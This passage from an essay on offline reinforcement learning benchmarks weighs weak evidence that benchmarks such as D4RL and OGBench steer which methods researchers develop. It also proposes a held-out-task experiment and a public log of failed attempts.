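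Most offline algorithms did not clearly outperform plain imitation on NeoRL's more cautious data. Methods that learn a simulator collapsed outside D4RL's running tasks, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that narrow original testing may explain why. If a method does well on one part of a benchmark but fails on another, its good score is weak evidence that it would work in a factory.

### The field without the benchmark

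Nobody can observe how offline RL would have developed without D4RL. CQL appeared two months after D4RL, too soon for the benchmark's mazes to have inspired the whole method. Researchers might also have made the same progress on some other set of tasks, or faster progress on a better one. *ImageNot* comes closest to testing such an alternative, and it suggests that the same designs would have won on a very different dataset. But Salaudeen and Hardt tested nine existing designs, most of them invented with ImageNet in mind, so the experiment can't show which designs researchers would have invented with another benchmark.

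OGBench's designers named some tasks as unsolved but not others that were about as hard, which happens to allow a comparison. On the published data, the best scores on three named tasks rose by 27, 13 and 6 points. The best scores on three unnamed tasks (the four-cube task, the 4×6 puzzle and the giant ant maze with short walks) changed by +3, −6 and 0 points. This is weak evidence that naming a task attracts effort, because the first two unnamed tasks are harder versions of the named ones and the papers behind the gains mostly had other aims.

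A planned experiment could give better evidence of how benchmarks steer research. The makers of a future suite could write scripts for 20 families of tasks, each with easy versions and two hard versions that no current method solves. They would publish one hard version from each of ten randomly chosen families and keep all the other hard versions private. Two years later, they would train every new method on all the tasks, public and private, with equal tuning.

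| Result after two years | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Larger gains on the published hard tasks only | Researchers tuned to those tasks |
| Larger gains on both hard tasks in the ten chosen families | Open tasks led to methods that generalize within a family |
| Similar gains in all 20 families | Open tasks had no effect, or their benefits spread to every family |

The last row is the design's main weakness. A method invented for four cubes may also help with puzzles, which would hide a real benefit. Twenty families is also a small sample, so the experiment could detect only a large effect.

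A cheaper test would copy the approach of *ImageNot*. OGBench's scripts are public, so a group could generate new mazes, robot bodies and objects at the original dataset sizes and train the main methods from 2020 to 2026 on them, again with equal tuning. If the methods ranked in the same order as in the published results, rankings in offline RL would be more reliable than the evidence so far suggests. Jackson and colleagues' fast implementations would make much of this affordable for a university laboratory.

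Benchmark maintainers could also collect failed attempts. Papers rarely report tasks on which a new method scored zero, so when the best score on a task stops improving, fifty methods may have failed or none may have been tried. A public log of every method that researchers ran on the four-cube task or the hardest drawing task, with its settings and dataset size, would show which happened.
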